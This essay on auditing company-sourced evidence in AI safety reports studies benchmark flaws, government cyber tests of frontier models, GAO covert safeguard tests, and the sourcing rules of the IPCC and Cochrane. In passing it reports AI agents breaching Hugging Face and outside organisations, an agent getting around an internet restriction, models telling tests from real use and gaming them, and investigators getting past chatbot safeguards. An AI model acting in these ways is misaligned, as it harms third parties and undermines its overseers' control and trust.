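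Correcting a benchmark score is harder when the test questions are at fault. The Report charts models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, using data from the research organisation Epoch AI. In February 2026, weeks after the Report appeared, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

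Those faulty tests affect at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, and make models look worse than they are, while exposure to the problems in training makes models look better. The charted scores could therefore be too high or too low, and no single adjustment would correct them. OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so its audit is also vendor-sourced evidence, but Epoch AI has since rated the benchmark "Flawed". The chart in the Report's PDF has not changed.

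Bengio and colleagues include their own report among the "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". For every important number, an auditor should open the latest version of the source, look for a correction notice or a list of changes, and record the date checked. METR's dated list of updates makes this easy, but many system cards and news articles have nothing similar.

### Fresh company results and slower outside ones

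Systematic figures on how far published AI research lags behind current models are hard to find, so an auditor may have to measure the lag in the report at hand. One way is to find the newest model tested in each cited experiment, count the months from that model's release to the report's, and take the median. Comparing the medians for references with and without the industry asterisk would show whether the evidence from outside industry is older.

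Developers publish results on the day they release a model, but independent results often come later. Hong's team published its paper six months after its last session. METR is much faster, with evaluations that typically take at least one to two weeks, but it can't cover everything. Bengio's team listed Gemini 3 Pro among current AI systems, but METR didn't add a result for it until 3 February, the day the Report came out. As of its May update, METR had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

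Outside evaluators usually need the developer's help to test a model quickly. METR's log dates its GPT-5 result to 6 August 2025, the day before the model was released and Hong's participants got access to it, so METR must have tested it before release, with OpenAI's permission. Evaluators who wait for the public release will publish later.

Report writers therefore have to choose between recent evidence from companies and older evidence from outsiders, or print both with their dates. If a developer and an outsider have run the same test on an older model, the gap between their results can help readers interpret the developer's result for a new one. Suppose the developer reported 60% for the old model and the outsider measured 50%. If the developer now reports 72% for its new model, a cautious reader might expect an outsider to get a result nearer 62%. This assumes that the test hasn't changed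 and that the developer's results are still too high by the same amount. One earlier comparison isn't enough to establish that the gap has stayed the same.

The age difference also makes a leave-out test harder to interpret. Removing the company sources usually removes the newest evidence too, leaving studies of weaker models. If the stated risk then falls, the companies may have exaggerated it, or the remaining studies may be too old to show it.

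## How company evidence changes the assessed risk, and how to test for it

AI developers benefit when people believe their models are powerful, and also when people believe the models are safe. Exaggerating a model's power makes the stated risk too high, while exaggerating its safety makes it too low. The likely direction of error therefore depends on what a claim is about.

| Subject of the company's claim | Result that helps the company | Effect of exaggeration on the stated risk |
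|---|---|---|
| What its model can do | High scores, striking feats | Too high |
| How well its safeguards work | Few successful attacks | Too low |
| What has gone wrong | Few incidents, quickly contained | Too low |
| Threats that its product helps to counter | A large and growing danger | Too high |

Companies sometimes act against these incentives, but the incentives are still a good reason to check claims about ability and safety separately. Suppose a system card states that a model could help hackers and that its filters block nearly all such requests. The first claim may overstate the risk and the second may understate it, and the two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

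### The case that companies understate risk

In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on their causes. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses this case to show that evidence about AI risk can be missing because publishing it would not have helped the company.

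They argue that a government that insists on strong evidence before acting will neglect risks that companies keep quiet about, that are hard to measure, or that have no precedent. They compare this with the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped persuade engineers to disregard safety warnings before the tenth. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies promoted research that cast doubt on the harm their products did, then used that doubt as a reason to delay regulation.

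Casper and colleagues see a warning sign in a 2024 article in which 17 researchers called for a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strong measures on AI. Five of the 17, including a Meta vice-president and co-founders of several technology firms, had ties to for-profit companies that the article didn't disclose. A later note stated that some authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't identify them. One of the five, Gaël Varoquaux, is a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, which lists him only under Inria, a French research institute.

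A company can also understate a risk by accident. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed. They also cite two reports in which outsiders gave models better supporting software and got more hacking ability out of them than pre-release tests had measured. Part of this evidence that developers understate risk also comes from a vendor, since one of the reports is by XBOW, which sells AI hacking tools and announced that it had doubled GPT-5's performance.

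When a company sets its own danger threshold, its choice can determine the result of the assessment. In Anthropic's biological-weapons trial, Claude Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 fell below the company's threshold of 2.8 but would have exceeded a threshold of 2.5.

Developers can reply that they publish what tobacco companies would have hidden, such as their uncertainty about whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. A developer that hid a danger would also risk lawsuits and lost customers if somebody got hurt. This reply is more convincing for catastrophic risks, which developers like to be seen taking seriously, than for harms to the environment and workers, which most barely report.

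### The case that companies overstate risk

A company's warning about its model can also advertise it. In April 2026, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, described the new Claude Mythos Preview as "extremely autonomous" in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). According to the article, the model can find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities", compared with about 500 that the earlier Opus 4.6 had found in open-source software. Anthropic also offered a remedy that day by launching a project to secure important software with the same model.

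Critics also suspect companies of using fear to win rules that would burden their rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using its report on the GTG-1002 espionage campaign to get open-source models regulated out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had released many of its models openly.

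Anthropic's conduct partly supports the opposite view. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release, which presumably cost it sales, and strict rules would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. Inventing claims about software flaws is also risky, because the software's maintainers can check them. But scarcity can make a product more desirable, and a large company can usually absorb the cost of regulation more easily than a small one.

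The critics' argument gives readers a reason to check Anthropic's claims, but not to reject them without checking, because neither critic showed that a particular measurement was false.

### How much sponsorship matters in medicine

Medicine has the best measurements of how commercial sponsorship affects results. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The papers compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with those that had other sponsors.

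| What the studies reported | Industry rate ÷ rate for other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment worked | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the treatment | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favoured the treatment | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| The conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 other studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of 100 industry studies would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show a difference.

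Random assignment and patient follow-up were about as good in industry studies as in others, and *blinding* (hiding who received which treatment) was better. Poor methods, as reviewers usually measure them, therefore did not explain the gap. Companies may instead have chosen weaker treatments for comparison, published selectively, or tested products that were more likely to work.

The figure of 1.27 can't be used to scale down AI companies' claims. It measures how often studies were favourable, not how much they inflated their results, so dividing a developer's 80% test score by 1.27 would be meaningless. It is also clear which drug trial results favour the company, whereas a high hacking score may help a developer's sales but create legal risk. Bias could be larger in AI because medicine has trial registers and regulators who can demand data. It could also be smaller, because anyone can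 test a model once it is public, while a drug trial takes years to repeat.

The review shows that competent research can still favour its sponsor. Its last row also suggests that auditors of AI reports could make a habit of reading a company's results before its summary.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the British test

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said that it had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks. It said that many were critical and that they included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. On the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called the model "strikingly capable" at computer security and promised technical details for some of the flaws.

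The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview that month. In one set of tests, called capture-the-flag exercises, the model had to break into systems and retrieve hidden text. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI also used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from scouting to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

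The results support Anthropic's general claim that Mythos Preview was a clear advance. They don't confirm that it had found thousands of flaws, because AISI tested attacks on a simulated network and did not count unknown flaws in real software. The people who maintain the affected software would have to confirm that number.

The simulation was also easier than a real attack. Testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A report that cited this test as proof that the model could break into a bank would overstate the risk, even though it was citing a government body.

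The test may also have understated what the model could do, because AISI limited how much text the model could process in each attempt and expected better results with a higher limit. The model succeeded in 3 of only 10 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computer systems, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

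The rise from 3 successes to 6 could be luck, though luck is a less convincing explanation for solving Cooling Tower. A report that cites only the April test would understate the current model's capability and omit that a second developer had matched the April result.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

An outside test can produce two very different scores for the same model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all solvable by people, in which a model has to work out the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

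Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard supporting software and 99.9% with a version that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information available to a model as it works. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models. OpenAI claimed in its announcement that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which fits only the higher score.

Both scores are correct. The higher one shows what Astra can do with software designed for it, which may be more relevant to risk because attackers can use good software too. The lower one is better for comparing models or measuring progress. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July. Comparing that with Astra's 99.9% would suggest that the best score more than tripled in six weeks, but it roughly doubled on a like-for-like basis.

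Expert reports should print both scores and name the set-up for each. If there is room for only one, the writers should choose based on the point they are making, not on which score the company announced.

### Covert tests by a US watchdog

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, interviewed eight AI developers about their safeguards for a 2024 assessment, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy transparency issues in commercial generative AI development*. In spring 2026, it tested the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

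All four chatbots resisted at first, but with less than 12 hours of testing on each, investigators got past the safeguards and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. After consulting experts, the GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) dates the report to 16 October and its public release to 18 November.

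OpenAI's own review gives a very different impression. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company examined 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and judged that three fell short of its current policy, a pass rate of just over 99%. But an attacker needs only a few useful answers. If each response independently had a 3-in-325 chance of failing, 325 responses would include at least one failure about 95% of the time. A developer that reports only the share of acceptable responses can make a safeguard look much stronger than it is against a persistent user.

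OpenAI objected that the GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT supplied from what investigators added. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the GAO agreed such a comparison would have been useful but considered it beyond the scope of its work. The tests are therefore strong evidence that safeguards could fail, but they don't show how much the chatbots added to the danger.

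MeriTalk adds that the GAO accepted three other limits Anthropic had raised. The tests covered only one point in time, included too few trials for statistical conclusions and couldn't support comparisons between the chatbots. OpenAI later repeated the requests with GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them, but nobody outside the company had verified that result, according to IBTimes UK.

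The GAO included the companies' responses in its report (WFTV, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, 2026), so readers can judge these objections for themselves.

### Who disclosed the incidents of 2026

Expert reports can include only disclosed incidents, and the company responsible isn't always the first to disclose them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its agents had probably caused it. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed accounts on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

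Other disclosures came from the developers. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic revealed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. In September, OpenAI reported within five days that an agent had got around a restriction on its internet access.

A delay doesn't prove that a company was hiding something, because it may not have known what its agents had done. That seems to have been true of OpenAI in the week after the Hugging Face attack. Either way, an expert report that stopped collecting evidence at the end of June would have left out all of these incidents, and its readers might have taken that as a sign that none were happening.

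### The leave-out test on a chapter about cyberattacks

An auditor can't repeat AISI's or the GAO's work for every claim in a report. But a leave-out test, which needs only the report and its reference list, can show which conclusions depend on companies. It works as follows:

1. List the chapter's key findings, and split any that make more than one claim.
2. For each finding, list the sources that the chapter cites where it discusses the point.
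3. Strike out the sources with an industry asterisk, along with any others that only repeat a company's data.
4. Grade the finding. It is *unchanged* if the remaining evidence supports it equally well, *weaker* if that evidence supports only a more cautious version, and *unsupported* if no evidence remains.
5. Put the sources back and repeat the test, striking out one company at a time.

The cyberattack chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a good example because its claims range from laboratory tests to real crimes. It cites 92 works, 32 of them (35%) marked with an asterisk, and its key findings contain 14 separate claims. The table shows the results of the test using the asterisks alone, so the second column may include some sources that repeat company data. The last column excludes only Anthropic, the one developer whose removal changes any grade.

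| Key finding, shortened | Sources left without companies | Grade without companies | Grade without Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can help with several parts of a cyberattack | 7 of 11 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| There is strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI | 2 of 15 | Weaker | Unchanged |
| It is uncertain whether AI has made attacks worse overall | None cited | Unchanged | Unchanged |
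| AI is good at finding software flaws | 5 of 7 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| AI is good at writing malicious code | 1 of 7 | Weaker | Unchanged |
| An AI agent found 77% of the flaws in a competition | 2 of 2 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| AI can't yet carry out whole attacks alone | 3 of 4 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| AI did much of the work in at least one real attack | 0 of 1 | Unsupported | Unsupported |
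| Nobody has reported a fully autonomous attack | None cited | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| AI's hacking abilities have improved since January 2025 | 2 of 3 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| AI companies often report attempted misuse | 0 of 5 | Unsupported | Unchanged |
| Safeguards include detecting malicious use | 0 of 3 | Unsupported | Weaker |
| AI can strengthen defences | 1 of 3 | Weaker | Unchanged |
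| Overly strict safeguards can hamper defenders | 3 of 3 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Without the company sources, eight claims are unchanged, three are weaker and three are unsupported. Most claims about what AI can do in tests are still supported. Claims about what attackers and companies are doing in the real world lose the most support.

The chapter's table of recent trends in cyber threats shows the same pattern. It cites 14 sources, 11 of them marked with asterisks as company sources. The three outside sources all concern phishing or influence operations, and the rows on stealing data and developing attacks cite only companies. At least eight of the 11 company sources come from firms that sell security products, such as Microsoft and CrowdStrike, which benefit when customers feel threatened.

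A policymaker who read the chapter without its company sources would learn that AI performs well in hacking tests but would see little direct evidence that attackers use it. The stated risk would therefore be lower. That doesn't show that the companies exaggerated, because attackers rarely explain their methods and companies are often the only ones who can observe them.

### Leaving out one company at a time

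Removing only Anthropic's sources cuts at least eight from the evidence but leaves just one claim unsupported. The claim that AI did much of the work in a real attack loses all its support, because it rests entirely on Anthropic's report about GTG-1002. The evidence on detecting malicious use also becomes weaker, because only a page from Amazon remains.

No grade changes when the auditor removes only OpenAI's, Google's or Microsoft's documents. For example, Google and Anthropic still report use by state-backed groups when OpenAI's documents are gone. However, one claim in the table of trends, that attackers are turning newly found flaws into weapons faster, loses its only source when Microsoft's documents are removed.

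This second round separates claims that depend on the whole industry from claims that depend on a single company. Most of the evidence that attackers use AI comes from companies, but from several of them, with different customers and different views of the problem. They aren't fully independent, because they could share a bias or repeat each other's cases. Their evidence is still harder to dismiss than one company's account of one campaign.

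### What the grades mean

"Unsupported" means that the chapter cites nothing else for a claim, which may still be true. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, then sees a company report that is twice as likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. The reader should become about 67% confident. Removing the report should return that confidence to 50%, not to zero.

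The usual remedy for an unsupported claim is to attribute it. In the body of the chapter, Bengio and colleagues write that "one AI developer reported" the largely automated attack, but in their list of key findings they present the attack as fact. Restoring the attribution there would tell readers who see only that list where the claim came from.

Some claims properly depend on company sources. Companies' own reports are the best evidence that "AI companies often report attempted misuse", so that claim's grade is not a problem. For the claim about detecting malicious use, companies can establish that they look for misuse, but readers need outside tests to know how much of it the companies catch.

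An "unchanged" grade can also mislead. The two claims with no cited sources cannot fail the test, because they have no sources to strike out. One of the seven outside sources for the first finding is a 2020 document about cyberattacks in general, so only six are likely to support a claim about today's AI.

The test of striking out sources also misses mistakes unrelated to companies. Bengio and colleagues state in their key findings that the agent that found 77% of the flaws placed in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. In the body of the chapter, they attribute the 77% to the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which the competitors used AI systems. They don't mention the ranking in that passage, and it probably comes from a different contest. An auditor would find this mistake by tracing the claim.

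A harsh grade may also reflect where the writers placed a citation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in January 2024 that attackers of all kinds were already using AI to some extent. The chapter cites that document only for the general point that AI can help with cyberattacks. If the writers had also cited it for attackers' actual use of AI, that claim would have had a third outside source.

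Before concluding that the companies exaggerated a risk, the auditor should add any outside evidence that has appeared since the report. For this chapter, that evidence mostly points towards higher risk. AISI saw Mythos Preview complete a simulated attack from start to finish, which the chapter's outside sources suggested AI could not yet do reliably. AI agents then attacked a real company in the Hugging Face breach. Both events suggest that the findings that passed the leave-out test understate the risk.

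## Sourcing rules for expert reports and what they achieve

An audit can show that a claim rests on one company's word, but usually only after officials have read the report. The organisations that publish expert reports can act earlier, by setting rules on who may write a report, which sources the writers may use and how they describe those sources. Climate science, intelligence and medicine have had such rules for years.

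### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that assesses climate research for governments but does no research itself. Its latest full assessment cited over 66,000 sources, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024).

In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC called the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "very high". In the next sentence, it predicted that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year, which would leave a fifth of the ice. The glaciers actually covered about 33,000 square kilometres. *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035* (Banerjee and Collins, 2010) traced the passage through earlier documents.

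| Year | Document | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov | All glaciers outside the polar regions shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 km² by 2350 |
| 1999 | Article in the Indian magazine *Down to Earth* | The same areas, now in a passage about the Himalayas, with the year 2035 |
| 2005 | Report by the conservation group WWF | The 2035 claim, taken from *New Scientist*, without the 500,000 km² figure |
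| 2007 | IPCC assessment | Nearly the magazine's wording, with the WWF report as the source |

An arithmetic error revealed the copying. One glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or about 23 metres a year. The magazine divided by 21 years instead and got 135 metres a year, and the IPCC's table had the same error. The WWF report had the correct figure, so it can't have been the source of the table.

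Reviewers had a chance to stop this. One pointed out that the two predictions contradicted each other. Another suggested papers on glaciers that might be growing, and the writers replied that they couldn't get the papers. The writers said they had revised the section in response to eight comments, but for five of those comments they changed nothing.

A third reviewer complained that the section had only one reference, and the WWF citation appeared in the next draft. Banerjee and Collins suspect that an author looked for a source to support text whose origin nobody remembered, though they call this speculation. If they are right, asking for a citation made the problem worse, because the report then cited a source that the claim hadn't come from.

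The IPCC already required authors to assess the quality of any source that hadn't been peer-reviewed and to mark it as unpublished in the reference list, but few sources in the 2007 assessment carried that label. With a label, readers would have known the WWF report's status, but they would still have had to open the report to find that it didn't contain the 500,000 figure.

The claim stayed in print for nearly three years. Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate a year on* reported that an extensive review had found no other substantial errors in the assessment. That is a good record for such a long document, and it suggests that the writers were usually more careful than they were with this claim.

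### What the IPCC changed

In March 2010 the UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, a body created by the world's science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's recommendations included setting clearer limits on acceptable sources and properly labeling those that had not been peer reviewed. The IPCC has said that its decisions of June 2012 completed its response to the review.

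The IPCC (2013) rules require authors to give priority to peer-reviewed work. Authors may use reports from industry, governments and other organisations if they take extra responsibility for checking them. They may not use blogs, social media, broadcasts or personal communications, and should generally avoid newspapers and magazines as sources of scientific information. All sources go into one reference list, and the rules don't require authors to mark those that lack peer review. The *International AI Safety Report* is stricter about labelling sources, although its asterisk system has gaps.

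The current rules would probably exclude the *Down to Earth* article, but they would still allow the WWF report. Rules based on document type would also work badly for AI. A ban on blogs could exclude METR's web posts about time horizons but admit a developer's system card because it was formatted as a report.

Questions about each source would work better. Stocker's *Notes on the Informal Task Group on Procedures* (2010) lists eight for IPCC authors to ask about material that has not been peer reviewed. They cover who produced it and why, who paid for it, whether anyone reviewed it, and whether other evidence agrees. One is whether readers might see the author or publisher as biased and, if so, "what caveats are needed". Someone writing an AI safety report could answer all eight about a system card in a few minutes and include the caveat in the text.

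The IPCC also publishes its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies once a report is final. Banerjee and Collins could reconstruct the failed review because those records were online. The same practice would show what Anthropic, OpenAI and the other industry reviewers asked Bengio's team to change. Reviewers might become less frank, and companies would need a way to flag confidential details privately. The number of comments should be manageable, since the IPCC handled about 37,000 on one volume of its 2007 assessment.

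*Review editors*, who don't write the chapter, check that its authors deal properly with reviewers' comments. The IPCC (2011) raised their number to between two and four per chapter. If the editors compare the replies with the revised text, this addresses what went wrong with the glacier section more directly than any rule about citing magazines.

The IPCC has a procedure for correcting mistakes that survive review. Anyone can report a mistake, and the IPCC posts confirmed corrections online. If the people involved can't agree, it can publish a "contested erratum" that explains the dispute. The procedure covers only errors that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time.

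The same procedure would correct the mix-up between two hacking competitions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It would not update the half-hour claim about programming tasks or fix the figures affected by METR's software mistake, because neither problem was apparent when the writers stopped collecting evidence. The procedure is also slow. When a chapter's authors deny an error, the IPCC has two months to appoint a review group, which then has two more months to respond.

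### Describing a source's weaknesses

Intelligence Community Directive 206, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, sets sourcing rules for the analysis that American intelligence agencies circulate. Analysts must cite their sources and describe what affects the sources' credibility, such as access to the information, possible bias, expertise and the age of the information. The directive also provides for a *source summary statement*, which sets out the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence as a whole and identifies the most important sources.

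For the 2025 espionage campaign, such a description might read: "Anthropic, which sells the model involved and holds the logs, estimated in November 2025 that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. No outside investigator has published a check of this estimate." A policymaker would learn much more from this than from an asterisk, and it adds only a line or two to the report.

But a source description can include only what the writer knows. Analysts who used Curveball's reports couldn't have described doubts that nobody had passed on to them. Writers of AI safety reports have the same problem when an evaluator's contract is confidential, but they can at least state that the terms of access are unknown.

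### Who may write the report

Cochrane, whose review of sponsored drug trials was discussed in the previous section, doesn't let companies with a stake in a review's findings fund it, or let their employees be authors. Since 2020 it has also required about two-thirds of each review team, including the lead author, to have no relevant financial conflicts.

These limits on conflicts of interest make it harder for a company to influence how reviewers interpret the evidence. They don't change what evidence is available, so a team with no conflicts may still have only the manufacturer's trials to review. They can also exclude the people who know the subject best, which would be a bigger loss in a field as small as AI evaluation.

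The IPCC's procedures had no rule on conflicts of interest when Stocker wrote in September 2010. He suggested distinguishing a risk of bias, as when an expert has strong opinions, from a real conflict, as when an expert would profit from the result. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy the following May, according to IISD's *Summary report, 10–13 May 2011* (2011).

The UN's AI panel has looser conflict-of-interest rules than Cochrane. Under the General Assembly's resolution of August 2025, members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, and no more than two may share an affiliation. These rules allow a developer's employee to serve, and Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind does. Cochrane would not let her write a review of her employer's product. One member in 40 is unlikely to control the text, but readers can judge a member's other interests only if the UN publishes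 the disclosures.

The *International AI Safety Report* lists contributors' affiliations, but its account of who writes and reviews it doesn't mention declarations of interest. The organisers may collect them privately. Publishing each writer's employers, paid advisory work, grants and shareholdings from the past three years would answer most questions about conflicts of interest, though it would reduce the writers' privacy.

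| Rule | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC limits on types of source | Claims taken from magazines or blogs | Bad reports, and false citations to acceptable ones |
| IPCC publication of comments | Reviewers' warnings that writers ignored | Errors that no reviewer noticed |
| Directive 206 | Sources with a motive, poor access or old information | Problems the analyst doesn't know about |
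| Cochrane limits on authors | Writers who would profit from the result | Bias in the studies they review |
| UN panel's disclosure rule | Members' conflicts, if the UN publishes them | Conflicts among the authors of cited work |
| AI report's asterisk | Documents that companies wrote or published | Outside documents that repeat company data |

### What an AI report could adopt

None of these rules would require an AI report to exclude company evidence. Its publishers could combine them with several other measures.

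| Measure | Benefit to readers | Cost or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Name the company in the sentence | They see who made the claim even when someone quotes it elsewhere | Summaries get longer, and some readers may dismiss sound evidence |
| State the number of root sources | Repeats stop looking like confirmation | The number gives no idea of quality |
| Date each measurement | They can spot outdated results | Many sources don't give the test date |
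| Publish a claim table | They can check the report's reasoning | It takes staff time, and critics may exploit small errors |
| Issue interim updates | They get newer evidence between editions | Old versions keep circulating |
| Commission replications | They get data from outside the company | It costs money and may need the developer's consent |

The *International AI Safety Report* already does some of this. Its asterisks appear beside reference numbers in the text as well as in the reference list. In a list near the front, Bengio and colleagues attribute the evidence on criminal use of AI to "security analyses by AI companies", but mention the biological-weapons tests without saying that the developers ran them. Naming the developers would take three or four words, which, unlike an asterisk, would probably remain when a minister's office copied the sentence into a briefing.

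A *claim table* has a row for each key finding, listing its sources, the label each source was given when someone traced it, the number of root sources and the dates of the measurements. If a report has 100 key findings with five documents each, and checking a document takes 20 minutes, the whole table would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of one person's work. A project with a secretariat of 14 could manage that, though difficult claims would take longer. Writers could start with the findings in the executive summary.

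Report writers need to describe the root sources as well as count them, for example as "one developer's internal test" or "two independent trials". "One root source" could mean a careful trial with 153 participants or an executive's remark, and a claim with three weak sources may be less reliable than a claim with one good one.

Interim updates can make sourcing harder to follow. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) supports the claim that developers could not rule out biological misuse by citing the project's own First Key Update. That reference has no asterisk. The next sentence, on the safeguards the companies reported adopting, cites three company documents, all with asterisks. A reader who checked only the first citation would think that the misuse claim had a non-industry source. An update should cite the original source again, even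 if the previous update already cited it.

Replications are the only measure in the table that produces new evidence. They would be most useful for claims that rest on one company's evidence and affect an expensive or urgent decision. Bengio and colleagues set a partial precedent by drawing on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for their 2026 scenarios and forecasts. Nobody can repeat an event such as the espionage campaign, but an independent investigator could examine the logs, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach.

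### When demanding better evidence delays action

The simplest rule would be to ban company sources. The leave-out test showed that this would weaken or remove the support for six of the 14 claims in the cyberattack chapter. A government that also required strong evidence before acting might then do nothing about AI-assisted crime, even though only the sourcing rule had changed.

Casper and colleagues object to this kind of reasoning, partly in response to *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the 2024 article they criticised for leaving out some authors' company ties. That article, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, argued that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks behind it should meet a high standard. It proposed four milestones, including research on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with other tools.

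A reasonable argument for this position is that a premature ban can be hard to reverse and may target the wrong danger. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, likewise argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understood AI's marginal risks.

Casper and colleagues reply that the answer depends on what a law requires. *Substantive* rules limit what developers can do, as a ban on an ingredient does in food law. *Process* rules govern how they do it, as a requirement for nutrition labels does. Casper's team accepts that weak evidence can justify delaying a substantive rule, but sees it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the evidence that governments lack.

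The paper lists 15 measures, including registering advanced models, assessing risks internally and externally, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. It compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that none fully required independent risk assessments, though China, the EU and South Korea partly required them.

Without such rules, companies may have reason not to look for problems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a possible defect could later help someone sue them. A duty to assess and record dangers would require companies to keep some record, although they could still word it cautiously with their lawyers in mind.

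Two objections to the 15 measures are that they would burden developers and could lead to stricter laws. Casper's team answers that the largest developers had already promised to do much of this work, and that any later restrictions would come because the new information had persuaded lawmakers. The first answer is less convincing for small companies, which have made fewer promises and have fewer staff. Developers would also still write much of the evidence, so experts would have more company documents to label and check in their reports.

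The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Bommasani's group had also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, although Casper's team complained that the group gave regulators no specific role in them. Bommasani and Casper both belong to the 2026 report's writing group.

### Laws that produce new evidence

Bommasani was later a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor had requested. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) summarise their approach as "trust but verify". They want developers to publish information to clear standards, and outsiders to verify safety claims and risk assessments. They also recommend legal protection for outside evaluators and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after release.

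They accept predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as harms that have already happened. They support verification with case studies from consumer products and the energy industry. These show why a company's expertise is useful and why its claims still need checking, but they can't show which verification method would work for AI.

The California report is more open than most about its review process. Bommasani and colleagues released a draft in March 2025, then included a chapter in the June version on the criticism they received and the changes they made. The chapter reveals less than the IPCC's full record but is much easier to read.

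The report's list of affiliations has the same weakness that Casper's team had criticised in the 2024 article, which left out five authors' company ties. Three of those authors appear in the report with only their universities. Fei-Fei Li co-led it, Percy Liang was a senior adviser and Ion Stoica reviewed the draft. The report's recommendations would put new duties on AI companies, so the omission is hardly evidence that the three favoured industry, but readers need to know about the ties to judge that for themselves.

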